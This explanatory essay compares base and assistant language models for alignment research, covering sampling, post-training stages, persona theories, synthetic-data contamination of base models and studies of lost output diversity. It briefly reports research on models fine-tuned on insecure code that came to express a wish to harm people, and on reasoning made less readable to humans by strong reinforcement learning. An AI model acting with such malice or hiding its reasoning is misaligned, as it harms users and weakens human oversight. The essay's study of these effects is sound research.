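# When alignment research should use untuned base models instead of assistants

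## What is a base model, and what does turning it into an assistant change?

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Its developers feed a neural network trillions of words from web pages, books, forums and computer code, and adjust it to get better at predicting which piece of text comes next. This phase is called pretraining. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude start this way. Their developers then train the network further, in a phase called post-training, so that it follows instructions and answers as one helpful character. The result is an assistant model, also called an instruct or chat model. A base model and the assistant made from it form a matched pair, and comparing the two on the same task is the most direct way to find out what post-training changed.

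Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, mostly work with assistants, partly because assistants are much easier to use. For some jobs, though, a base model may be better because of how the two kinds of model differ in what they produce when given text.

### Prediction and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, uses the example "The study found that". A model might then assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

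Pretraining adjusts these probabilities. The training program looks up the token that came next in the document and computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. It then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the document already contains the correct next token.

The pretraining loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training data. Suppose a context continues one way in 70% of documents and another way in 30%. A network that assigns 70% probability to the first continuation has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A network that assigns it 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because the loss is so high in the other 30% of cases. Pretraining therefore pushes the network toward a distribution in which rare continuations keep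 a small but real share of the probability, rather than toward a single best answer.

To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network therefore defines a distribution over entire documents, and a hundred runs on one prompt give a hundred samples from it.

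Users can reshape this distribution with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is about 2.7 times as likely as "students" at τ = 1. The ratio grows to 7.1 at τ = 0.5 and shrinks to 1.6 at τ = 2. Near zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which Barolo notes makes the text repetitive and the output the same every time. High temperatures make both sensible alternatives and nonsense more likely, so many programs also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability of p. A researcher who wants to measure what the network learned should leave τ at 1 and keep every token.

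### One request, two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early assistant built from the company's base model GPT-3. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon and took pictures. GPT-3 instead produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang, and evolution to a six-year-old.

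That is a reasonable prediction, even though it looks like a failure, because a line like this one, alone at the top of a page, could easily open a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Another sample might have answered the request, or turned it into the first post of a forum thread, with replies from people who found the question silly.

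To get an answer reliably from a base model, a researcher writes the beginning of a document in which the answer comes next. The request can become the heading of an entry in a children's encyclopedia, followed by the entry's first few words. The researcher can also put several answered questions before the request, so that another answer is the likely continuation. This is called many-shot prompting when the number of examples is large. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and only narrows down what sort of document the model is continuing.

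Prompting a base model with example questions and answers takes care, because the prompt can carry more information than the researcher intends. One wrong answer among the examples makes further wrong answers more probable, because pages that contain one mistake tend to contain others. Nothing in particular makes a base model stop after the answer, so it often goes on to write the next question, which the researcher has to trim.

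Prompting a base model to follow instructions does not make it as helpful as an assistant. OpenAI's paid raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's even when GPT-3 had a prefix meant to make it follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. An assistant is therefore the better choice when the job is simply to carry out a request well, and any case for using a base model has to rest on some other advantage.

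### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on a far smaller set of texts that demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants. For InstructGPT, people wrote these demonstrations in response to prompts from OpenAI's customers.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and with that penalty the training has a known ideal endpoint:

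π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. When β is small, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring answers. This is one cause of mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few typical answers where many would be acceptable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference.

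Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses an automatic test instead of human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training reinforces whatever text led to success. Nobody demonstrates the reasoning, so this stage can favour ways of solving problems that no person ever wrote down.

Most companies publish little about these steps, and mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, has blurred the line between pretraining and post-training. The research institute AI2, however, publishes the data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights at different points in training) for its OLMo models. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) follows the effects of persona prompts through the base, SFT, DPO and final stages. With checkpoints like these,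 researchers can trace a change to the stage that caused it, whereas an ordinary matched pair shows only the total change.

### Selecting a character, or building one

In 2022 OpenAI described its fine-tuning procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Two related theories develop this idea.

The older view is the simulator view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. It compares a base model to the laws of physics: the network is a rule that carries a scene forward one token at a time, and the scene may contain characters who plan, lie or know chemistry. Those traits belong to the characters, and the same rule will continue a scene whose characters have the opposite traits, so the question of whether "the model" is honest has no answer until someone specifies a prompt. The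 argument relies on how pretraining works. The loss compares each prediction with existing text, and the network's outputs never affect what comes next in that text, so training does not favour predictions that steer events toward a goal. Enthusiasts of cyborgism, who steer base models by hand as partners in writing and thinking, largely adopt this view.

Marks and colleagues extend this picture to assistants with their persona selection model, though they don't claim that the general idea is original. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to produce a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who is speaking. If training rewards output y in response to input x, the network gives more weight to characters who would respond to x with y.

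This explains some otherwise odd results. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to slip security holes into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. Other researchers then trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, and the models did not become broadly malicious. The second experiment is more persuasive because the outputs are the same and only what they imply about the speaker differs.

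Other findings show that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built. Anthropic researchers found a direction in models' internal activity, the *assistant axis*, with roles such as consultant and analyst at one end and ghost and hermit at the other. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the base versions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can identify emotional content from a base model's activity as accurately as from a tuned model's. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants trained on stories picked up traits from the characters most like them, and the effect also appeared in base models prompted with a few examples to play a role. These results don't rule out that post-training also adds something new, and Marks and colleagues warn that reused structures may be easier to find.

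Their own tests of whether assistants and base models behave alike gave mixed results. Given the request "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, the assistant Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a programming notebook's file, much as a base model might. In another test, the researchers wrote a user message saying that the task would be a harmless dice problem if a coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails, and ended the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, it still favoured the outcome leading to the task that the assistant tends to prefer, while the base model typically split about evenly between the two. Post-training had changed the model's prediction about a coin in text where the Assistant wasn't speaking, which is hard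 to describe as only the choice of a character.

Critics think that both accounts fit heavily trained characters poorly. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic made character training an explicit stage of its fine-tuning, and one commenter in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory does not describe models trained this way well. A character has to exist already before training can select it. Marks and colleagues partly concede this point. They want an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off and able to coordinate with many copies of itself, traits that are rare in fiction, and they describe Anthropic's written constitution for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new archetype.

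*how does reinforcement learning affect models*, a LessWrong post, accepts that supervised fine-tuning works roughly like choosing among personas but argues that strong reinforcement learning does not. Under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become less readable to humans, which a shift from a rude persona to a polite one would not cause. Another commenter argued that the persona theory could also have explained the opposite result, in which training on insecure code left the models otherwise decent, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no ill will. An author replied that the training examples looked far worse than ordinary carelessness and that the relevant measure is the rise in malice over the original model. This answers the insecure code objection reasonably well, but the theory still needs to make predictions in advance.

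Marks and colleagues did not find that their model predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they think it could become much less useful. Selection seems a good description of a lightly tuned assistant, but a doubtful one of an assistant after long reinforcement learning. A researcher can look for the assistant's character in the base model if post-training selected it, but the base model may hold little trace of a character that post-training built.

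### What researchers might use a base model for

One use of base models is writing test data. Red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly, needs prompts that vary as much as those of real users. So do audits, which use simulated conversations or tasks to test how a model tends to behave. A base model might supply that variety better than an assistant, because it learned to continue text by millions of writers, while the assistant learned to sound like a single helpful character. Another use is measuring uncertainty. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. Pretraining rewards something close to this, probabilities that match frequencies, but preference training has no such target.

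Base models may also be better at simulating people. In his Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that simulating users is a different problem from building an assistant, and that base models are the right starting point for it. Finally, base models can provide evidence about the tuned model, both about abilities it has but does not show and about where its behaviour came from. In the coin-flip test, for example, researchers needed the base model's even split to tell whether the tuned model's tilt toward heads came from post-training or from the way people write about coins.

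## Are the base models available today really untuned?

The coin-flip test worked because Anthropic's researchers could treat the base model as evidence of how people write about coins. That assumption is getting harder to make because developers now train most "base" models partly on text that other language models wrote, and often on questions and instructions paired with answers. Such a model may have learned the assistant format before post-training begins.

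Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction on demonstrations, so a developer who mixes the same demonstrations into the pretraining data gets some of the same effect and can still call the result a pretrained model. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, argued in a 2026 talk, *The Base Model is Dead*, that the names of the training stages have become uninformative. He would distinguish only between learning from supplied text and reinforcement learning.

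### How assistant text got into pretraining

Base models get a lot of their instruction data in mid-training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training mix for AI2's OLMo 2 models contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of instruction data. The mix for the next generation, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), again includes FLAN, along with fine-tuning examples from the earlier post-training project Tülu 3 and worked reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

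They also tested whether this helped by comparing two mid-training runs with the same number of tokens, one with the instruction and reasoning data and one without. Including the data raised the average score on their tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. No category got worse. Developers therefore have a good reason to include such data even if they never plan to make an assistant.

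Mid-training is short compared with pretraining. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. But Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorize most strongly near the end of training, so the instruction data may matter more than its share of the training data suggests.

Developers also add synthetic text much earlier, mostly through rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites existing web pages in other styles and formats. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on such text beat all but the strongest of the 8-billion-parameter models it was compared with, when all were trained for the same length. Singh's explanation is that reinforcement learning now adds real capability, and that it works better when the starting model has already seen conversations and step-by-step reasoning.

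Companies also train on datasets like these that other companies have published. *EngGPT2* (2026) trained on an instruction-style dataset from NVIDIA, part of which was generated by Chinese models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. An assistant can therefore influence another company's base model through a third company's dataset. Even a developer who adds no such data will still train on chatbot output that people have posted online.

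### Three recipes

GPT-3, from 2020, is still many people's idea of a base model. According to Singh, about 85% of its training mixture came from the web, weighting each source by how often it was sampled in training. The mixture had no dedicated code dataset, and the web then contained very few conversations with AI assistants.

Singh contrasts this with 15% for a recent Microsoft model. That model's technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives 14.9% for web text, but this doesn't measure the same thing as the figure Singh compares it with. It covers only general web text, and the report's table counts science pages, mathematics pages and PDFs from the web separately. The clearer change is that code makes up 54.6% of the mixture.

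Microsoft AI used no model-generated text in pretraining and tried to filter such text out of the pages it collected. Language models could delete passages from a page but not add any. Mid-training drew on the same corpus. On Microsoft's own tests, the resulting base model, MAI-Base-1, predicted unseen code, science and mathematics better than the base versions of DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi-K2. This suggests that a strong base model doesn't need assistant text. However, more than half of the training tokens came from code, so the corpus is an odd sample of human writing.

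NVIDIA took the opposite approach. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token pretraining corpus that includes three groups of synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning, for code, science and general topics. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the family, lists the same three groups. NVIDIA also generated new questions modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks. Adding these to the training data of a related base model raised the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9.

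One of NVIDIA's additions is a set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with reasoning written by a Qwen3 model. This should worry alignment researchers in particular, because if they ask the Nemotron base model for moral judgements to learn what pretraining on human text produces, they may partly be measuring Qwen3's influence.

### TrueBase, an early checkpoint

Arcee AI tried to meet the demand for a base model without instruction data. In January 2026 it released three versions of Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters. Preview is a lightly tuned assistant. Base is the finished pretrained model, trained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a checkpoint from the same run at 10 trillion tokens. Arcee AI wrote in its announcement, *Trinity Large*, that most base releases contain some instruction data and that TrueBase has none. TrueBase also predates the learning-rate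 anneal, in which the developer gradually shrinks the training steps so that the model settles.

The model cards, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, show the cost of stopping early.

| Test | TrueBase (%) | Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 51.6 | 66.0 |
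| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 65.2 |

Factual recall hardly changes, while mathematics improves a lot, which is consistent with the later training phases containing more mathematics and code. TrueBase can handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with 512,000 for Base, so it is a poor choice for continuing a long agent transcript.

TrueBase's training data does include model-written text, however. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project's 20-trillion-token corpus. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, sometimes as pairs of questions and answers. All phases of training used the same kinds of data in different proportions. If the synthetic text was spread evenly, it made up roughly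 two-fifths of TrueBase's training data.

In defence of this, VentureBeat reported that the aim was to condense web pages, not to teach one model to talk like another. That distinction is reasonable. But while a rewritten blog post can keep its author's facts and opinions, it loses the original sentences, which researchers need to study how varied human writing is.

It is also unclear how much the two checkpoints differ in instruction data. Arcee AI singles out TrueBase as the one without any, but the model card for Base also lists its instruction data as "None". The pair is useful for comparing earlier with later pretraining, but it can't isolate the effect of instruction data, because Base also had 7 trillion more training tokens, an anneal and a different mix of subjects.

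### Olmo 3 and full disclosure

AI2 deliberately included instruction data in the training of the finished Olmo 3 base models (7 and 32 billion parameters). But its release covers every stage of training, so researchers can see exactly what data was used. Someone who suspects a behaviour came from mid-training can search the mid-training data for examples of it, then run the checkpoint from just before that stage to see whether the behaviour was already there.

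That earlier checkpoint is probably the best available starting point for many experiments. Its training text was mostly crawled web pages and academic PDFs, although recent crawls also contain some chatbot text. The main drawback is its size, because results from a 32-billion-parameter model may not carry over to models many times larger.

### Older models as a reference

Some researchers have preferred a model that predates the problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared how well various models continue human texts in the same style. Its most important base model was OpenAI's davinci-002. The researchers could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on other models' output, so they likened davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before atomic testing.

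Old base models have two drawbacks. First, their training data contains nothing about recent events and little or nothing about modern coding agents, so they are unlikely to write a convincing transcript of one. Second, no current assistant was built from them, so if davinci-002 and a 2026 assistant behave differently, the cause could be post-training, but it could equally be size, data or architecture.

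Hosted models can also disappear. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled davinci-002 for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and recommended two assistants, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, as replacements. By November, OpenAI no longer listed davinci-002 among upcoming retirements. After a shutdown, the standard interface stops accepting requests, so other groups can no longer repeat experiments on the model, as they could with downloaded weights.

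### Which base models can researchers get?

Several very large base models are available for download. NVIDIA published the 550-billion-parameter base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large 3, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 as other public base models. Microsoft AI tested its own model against downloadable ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Google's much smaller Gemma 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on all four tests. For people with less hardware, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) offers a 120-billion-parameter base model and lists Ling-flash-Base-2.0 and GLM-4.5-Air-Base as competing models.

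Open weights don't always include a base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B only in its tuned form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their flagship assistants but keep the base models private, so outsiders can't pair Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini with its base model.

Exceptions depend on private arrangements. OpenAI once let selected researchers use the base version of GPT-4, and it tells customers they may sometimes be able to keep a retired model running on dedicated capacity. Neither arrangement is much help to someone trying to check a published result.

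### How to check a supposed base model

The developer's account of the training data is the first thing to read. Warning signs include named instruction datasets, categories labelled "SFT", synthetic questions and answers, rephrased web text and reasoning traces. A brief statement that there was no instruction data, as in the Trinity cards, is weak evidence because it leaves unclear whether rewritten question-and-answer pages count as instruction data.

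Next, a researcher can give the model a bare question and see whether it answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or continued it. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained them on questions joined directly to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they called it "nearly pure".

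A related test uses an empty chat template. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a template wraps each message in special markers that show whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. If a supposed base model receives only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and writes a polite, well-formed reply, it was almost certainly trained on chat data.

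Failing the template test proves much less. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and treats this as a sign that the chat format comes from post-training. But Ettinger and colleagues replaced the special markers in their instruction data with blank lines between messages. In trials that kept the markers, the model emitted them in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. A model trained without the markers can follow instructions and still fail on chat-formatted prompts.

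Researchers can also sample text from neutral openings, such as the first line of an interview or a forum profile, and count how often the speaker claims to be an AI. A claim to be a particular assistant is stronger evidence of tuning than a general claim to be an AI, which could come from fiction. The count needs a baseline because any recent web crawl contains some such claims. The ideal baseline is an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

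Checkpoints help with the other tests too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release with thousands of them. If the rate of AI claims jumps when mid-training begins, the mid-training data is the likely cause. A slow rise throughout pretraining suggests the cause is web text.

### What contamination does to a comparison

Suppose an uncontaminated base model flatters the user in 5% of its answers and the assistant does so in 35%. Post-training and any assistant text in pretraining together account for the 30-point difference. If the released base model has picked up some flattery from synthetic data and flatters the user in 20% of its answers, comparing it with the assistant shows a difference of only 15 points. A researcher would then underestimate the effect of assistant training, and might also attribute the 20% to ordinary human writing. Similarly, a base model's refusals may come from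 synthetic data rather than ordinary human writing.

Synthetic text can also make the measured change too large. If the text came from an assistant with a different style, post-training may have to undo that style first. Prompt format can exaggerate the change as well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five mathematics tests with no template, but 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work. Liu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may then only restore an ability that the wrong template had disrupted. Measuring improvement from 0.0% would therefore overstate how much mathematics the training taught the model.

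Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets in some public data and removed them from their own mid-training mix. They note that when these sets remain in the training data, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as with correct rewards. A gain after post-training may then reflect answers the base model had already memorized.

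## How much variety does post-training remove, and why?

janus, who set out the simulator view, had written a lot of fiction with OpenAI's base model davinci. In 2022 janus tried the same with text-davinci-002, a tuned model, and kept getting one story. The prompt began an anonymous forum post by a lawyer for LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and in sample after sample the lawyer left almost as soon as the story had started.

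janus collected cases like this in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, borrowing the term from GANs, an older kind of generative model with a similar fault. The simplest case was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97. When janus reworded the request, the favourite often changed, but the model usually still gave its top choice somewhere between 10% and 70% of the probability. It even favoured one result when the prompt described the roll of a fair die. One prompt that did produce a fairly flat distribution was written to look like a session in the programming language Python.

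The tuned model also returned to its usual answers after its text was altered. janus took its reply to "Are bugs real?", inserted a strange sentence about people mistaking shadows for substance, and let the model continue at temperature zero. The reply ended with exactly the same sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors and found nothing like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

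The post's original title gave RLHF as the cause. janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction, but stood by the observations. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four prompts for random numbers, neither the base model nor the tuned models were consistently more varied. The lawyer story was also weak evidence, because someone also left in six of ten samples from the base model davinci at temperature 0.3.

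The follow-up mostly measured the entropy of the next token, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when many tokens have a fair chance. Using natural logarithms, entropy is 2.40 when eleven numbers are equally likely and 0.56 when one has a 90% chance and the other ten have 1% each. One commenter objected that this measure can miss a collapse that builds up over a whole text, and gave the example of an OpenAI model, trained too hard to write positive text, whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model may have many likely options for each word and still always reach the same ending. The objection is a good one, and later studies have compared whole outputs.

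### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) avoids the confusion over OpenAI's training methods by using Llama 3.1, whose base version is public. It compares the base model with four tuned versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct and three from AI2's Tülu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO, and the full recipe with reinforcement learning). It tests each model at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

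West and Potts first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. Every tuned model favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. They measured the distance from an even spread with the χ² statistic, which is zero when every number comes up equally often. The tuned models' χ² values were roughly ten or more times the base model's. But the base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference. People asked for a random number also favour 7.

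Next they asked for sequences of ten random integers. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions came closer to an even spread than the base model did, by avoiding repeats. The most common number of repeats was zero for every tuned model, but three for both the base model and a real random number generator. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries. A count of how often each number appears would therefore have ranked some tuned models above the base model, although the base model imitated the random process better.

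In the games, the opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. The net score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Against this opponent, a player who chooses evenly at random scores 0 on average in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 as the hider in hide-and-seek, which was the model's role.

| 70B model | Number sequences (χ², lower is more even) | Rock-paper-scissors (net) | Hide-and-seek (net) |
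|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.2 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | 21.8 | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | 22.9 | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full | 18.3 | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.6 | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model also lost at rock-paper-scissors, so it is a worse source of randomness than a one-line program, but it was harder to predict than its tuned versions. In a typical round it gave its most likely move a probability of about 50%, whereas Llama-Instruct sometimes gave one move almost 100%. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are.

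In the poetry test, West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. The base model ranked first for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness and only once for overall preference. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but it suggests how training on human preferences could lead to agreeable, predictable verse.

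### Following one model through post-training

Finding out which stage removes the variety requires checkpoints from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used thirteen checkpoints of AI2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* One is the base model. Three come from the Think line, which AI2 trained to reason at length before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. AI2 produced the other six, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

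Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen outputs per prompt from each checkpoint on fifteen tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions of value. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. For *K* outputs with embeddings *e*, the score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

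D = 1 − [2 / K(K − 1)] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over i < j

On the first measure, identical outputs score 0. The Vendi score uses the same similarities between outputs to calculate an effective number of different outputs. For example, sixteen outputs made up of two unrelated texts, each repeated eight times, would have a Vendi score of 2. A third measure, EAD, counts distinct words and short phrases and corrects for length. A fourth uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of outputs agree with or contradict each other.

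This table shows the semantic diversity that each stage removed, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By the end, the effective number of different outputs had dropped from about 3.4 in sixteen to about 1.8. Both lines finished in nearly the same place, but almost all of Think's loss came during SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The Think demonstrations came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct demonstrations came from a wider range of sources. AI2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT model, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity across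 tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet varied only the number of teacher models.

In story writing, EAD, a measure based on distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think model used more varied words but told more similar stories. Someone who checked only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training had increased variety.

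The measured loss may be an underestimate, for two reasons. First, every model sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although AI2 recommends a temperature of 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's semantic diversity by 11% on average, so the loss would look somewhat larger if each model used its recommended settings. Second, the base model had seen instruction data in mid-training. If that data had already narrowed its outputs, the loss from a truly untuned model would be larger still.

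### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

A model that gives sixteen different wrong answers to an arithmetic problem scores well on diversity, but losing that variety does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the loss of diversity among all outputs with the loss among correct outputs alone, on six tasks where a program can check the answer. Any loss among the correct outputs can't come from removing errors.

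On MBPP, a set of small programming problems, diversity fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model over all outputs, and from 0.196 to 0.064 over correct ones. These are drops of 0.202 and 0.132, so about 65% of the loss was real narrowing. The text of the study gives 38% for MBPP, which doesn't fit these scores, so its shares for the other tasks are probably best read as rough: 83% for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for HumanEval, another programming test. The base model rarely wrote a working program on HumanEval, so most of its variety there was broken code.

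This method can't divide up the loss of diversity on stories and questions of value, because they have no answer key and many different answers can be good. On a set of questions about contested values, both final models kept 22% of the base model's diversity, which matters for anyone who wants to simulate survey respondents. On stories, they kept 37%, but GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. The final models are therefore a better choice for a user who wants one story, but a worse one for a researcher who wants a thousand stories that differ from each other.

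### Size makes the gap wider

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that the variety of models' stories rose with model size among base models and fell with size among tuned ones. The rise might be expected, since larger models know more. They used matched pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled the stories on eight features, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and Springer and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of the labels. They credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting the decline in tuned models.

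The proposed explanation is that a larger model fits the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of content. Two further results support this explanation. Models that predicted held-out fine-tuning examples better wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further.

The rise among base models may not hold for every task. In West and Potts' test with single random integers, the 70-billion-parameter models, including the base models, were further from an even spread than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Qwen2.5 is also a doubtful example of an untuned model, since its base versions answered every bare question that Liu and colleagues gave them. Still, if the gap grows with size, studies of small open models will tend to understate how much variety the largest assistants have lost.

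### Why training concentrates the probability

In preference training, the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀ is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. For a fixed prompt, the training maximizes:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

To find the best π, differentiate with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

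r(y) − β[log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the endpoint described earlier, π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). For any two answers *a* and *b*, the constant cancels:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

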